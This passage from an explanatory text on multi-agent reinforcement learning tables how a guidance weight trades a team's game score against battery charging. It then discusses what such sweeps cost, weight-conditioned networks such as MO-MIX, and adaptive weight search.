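| 0 | 84 | 48% | – |
| 0.3 | 88 | 70% | None, the score rises |
| 1 | 87 | 86% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 80 | 93% | 1 |
| 10 | 52 | 96% | 9.3 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 improves both measures. The next increase lowers the game score by 1 point and raises charging by 16 percentage points, a trade most operators would accept. Going from 1 to 3 lowers the score by 7 points and raises charging by another 7 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a flat battery causes, but the last increase is rarely worthwhile.

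The rise from 84 to 88 also shows that the team without guidance was scoring lower than it could. If training always found the best policy, a larger weight could never raise the score or reduce the outcome, so either change is a sign of learning effects or noise. When either happens, the designer should report the change in score against both baselines. A weight of 1 gains 3 points compared with no guidance and loses 1 point compared with the best score in the sweep. The second figure is the better estimate of how many points the team gives up for the outcome, because the team reached 88 with a weight of 0.3.

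A sweep takes a lot of training. Xia and Herrmann divided 5 million steps equally among their team preferences, so ten preferences would have left 500,000 steps for each policy. A single network can instead take the weight as an input and learn to act well for every weight. In Xia and Herrmann's tests, one such method, MO-MIX, covered much less area than the best methods with separate policies, though it also used a coarser set of actions. Another option is to use earlier results to choose the next weight, as Durugkar and colleagues did. This matters most when each agent has its own weight, because five settings for each of four agents already make 625 combinations. However, Durugkar and colleagues searched only for the best team score. A designer who also wants the outcome has to specify how many points it is worth, or set a minimum score and search for the best outcome that meets it.
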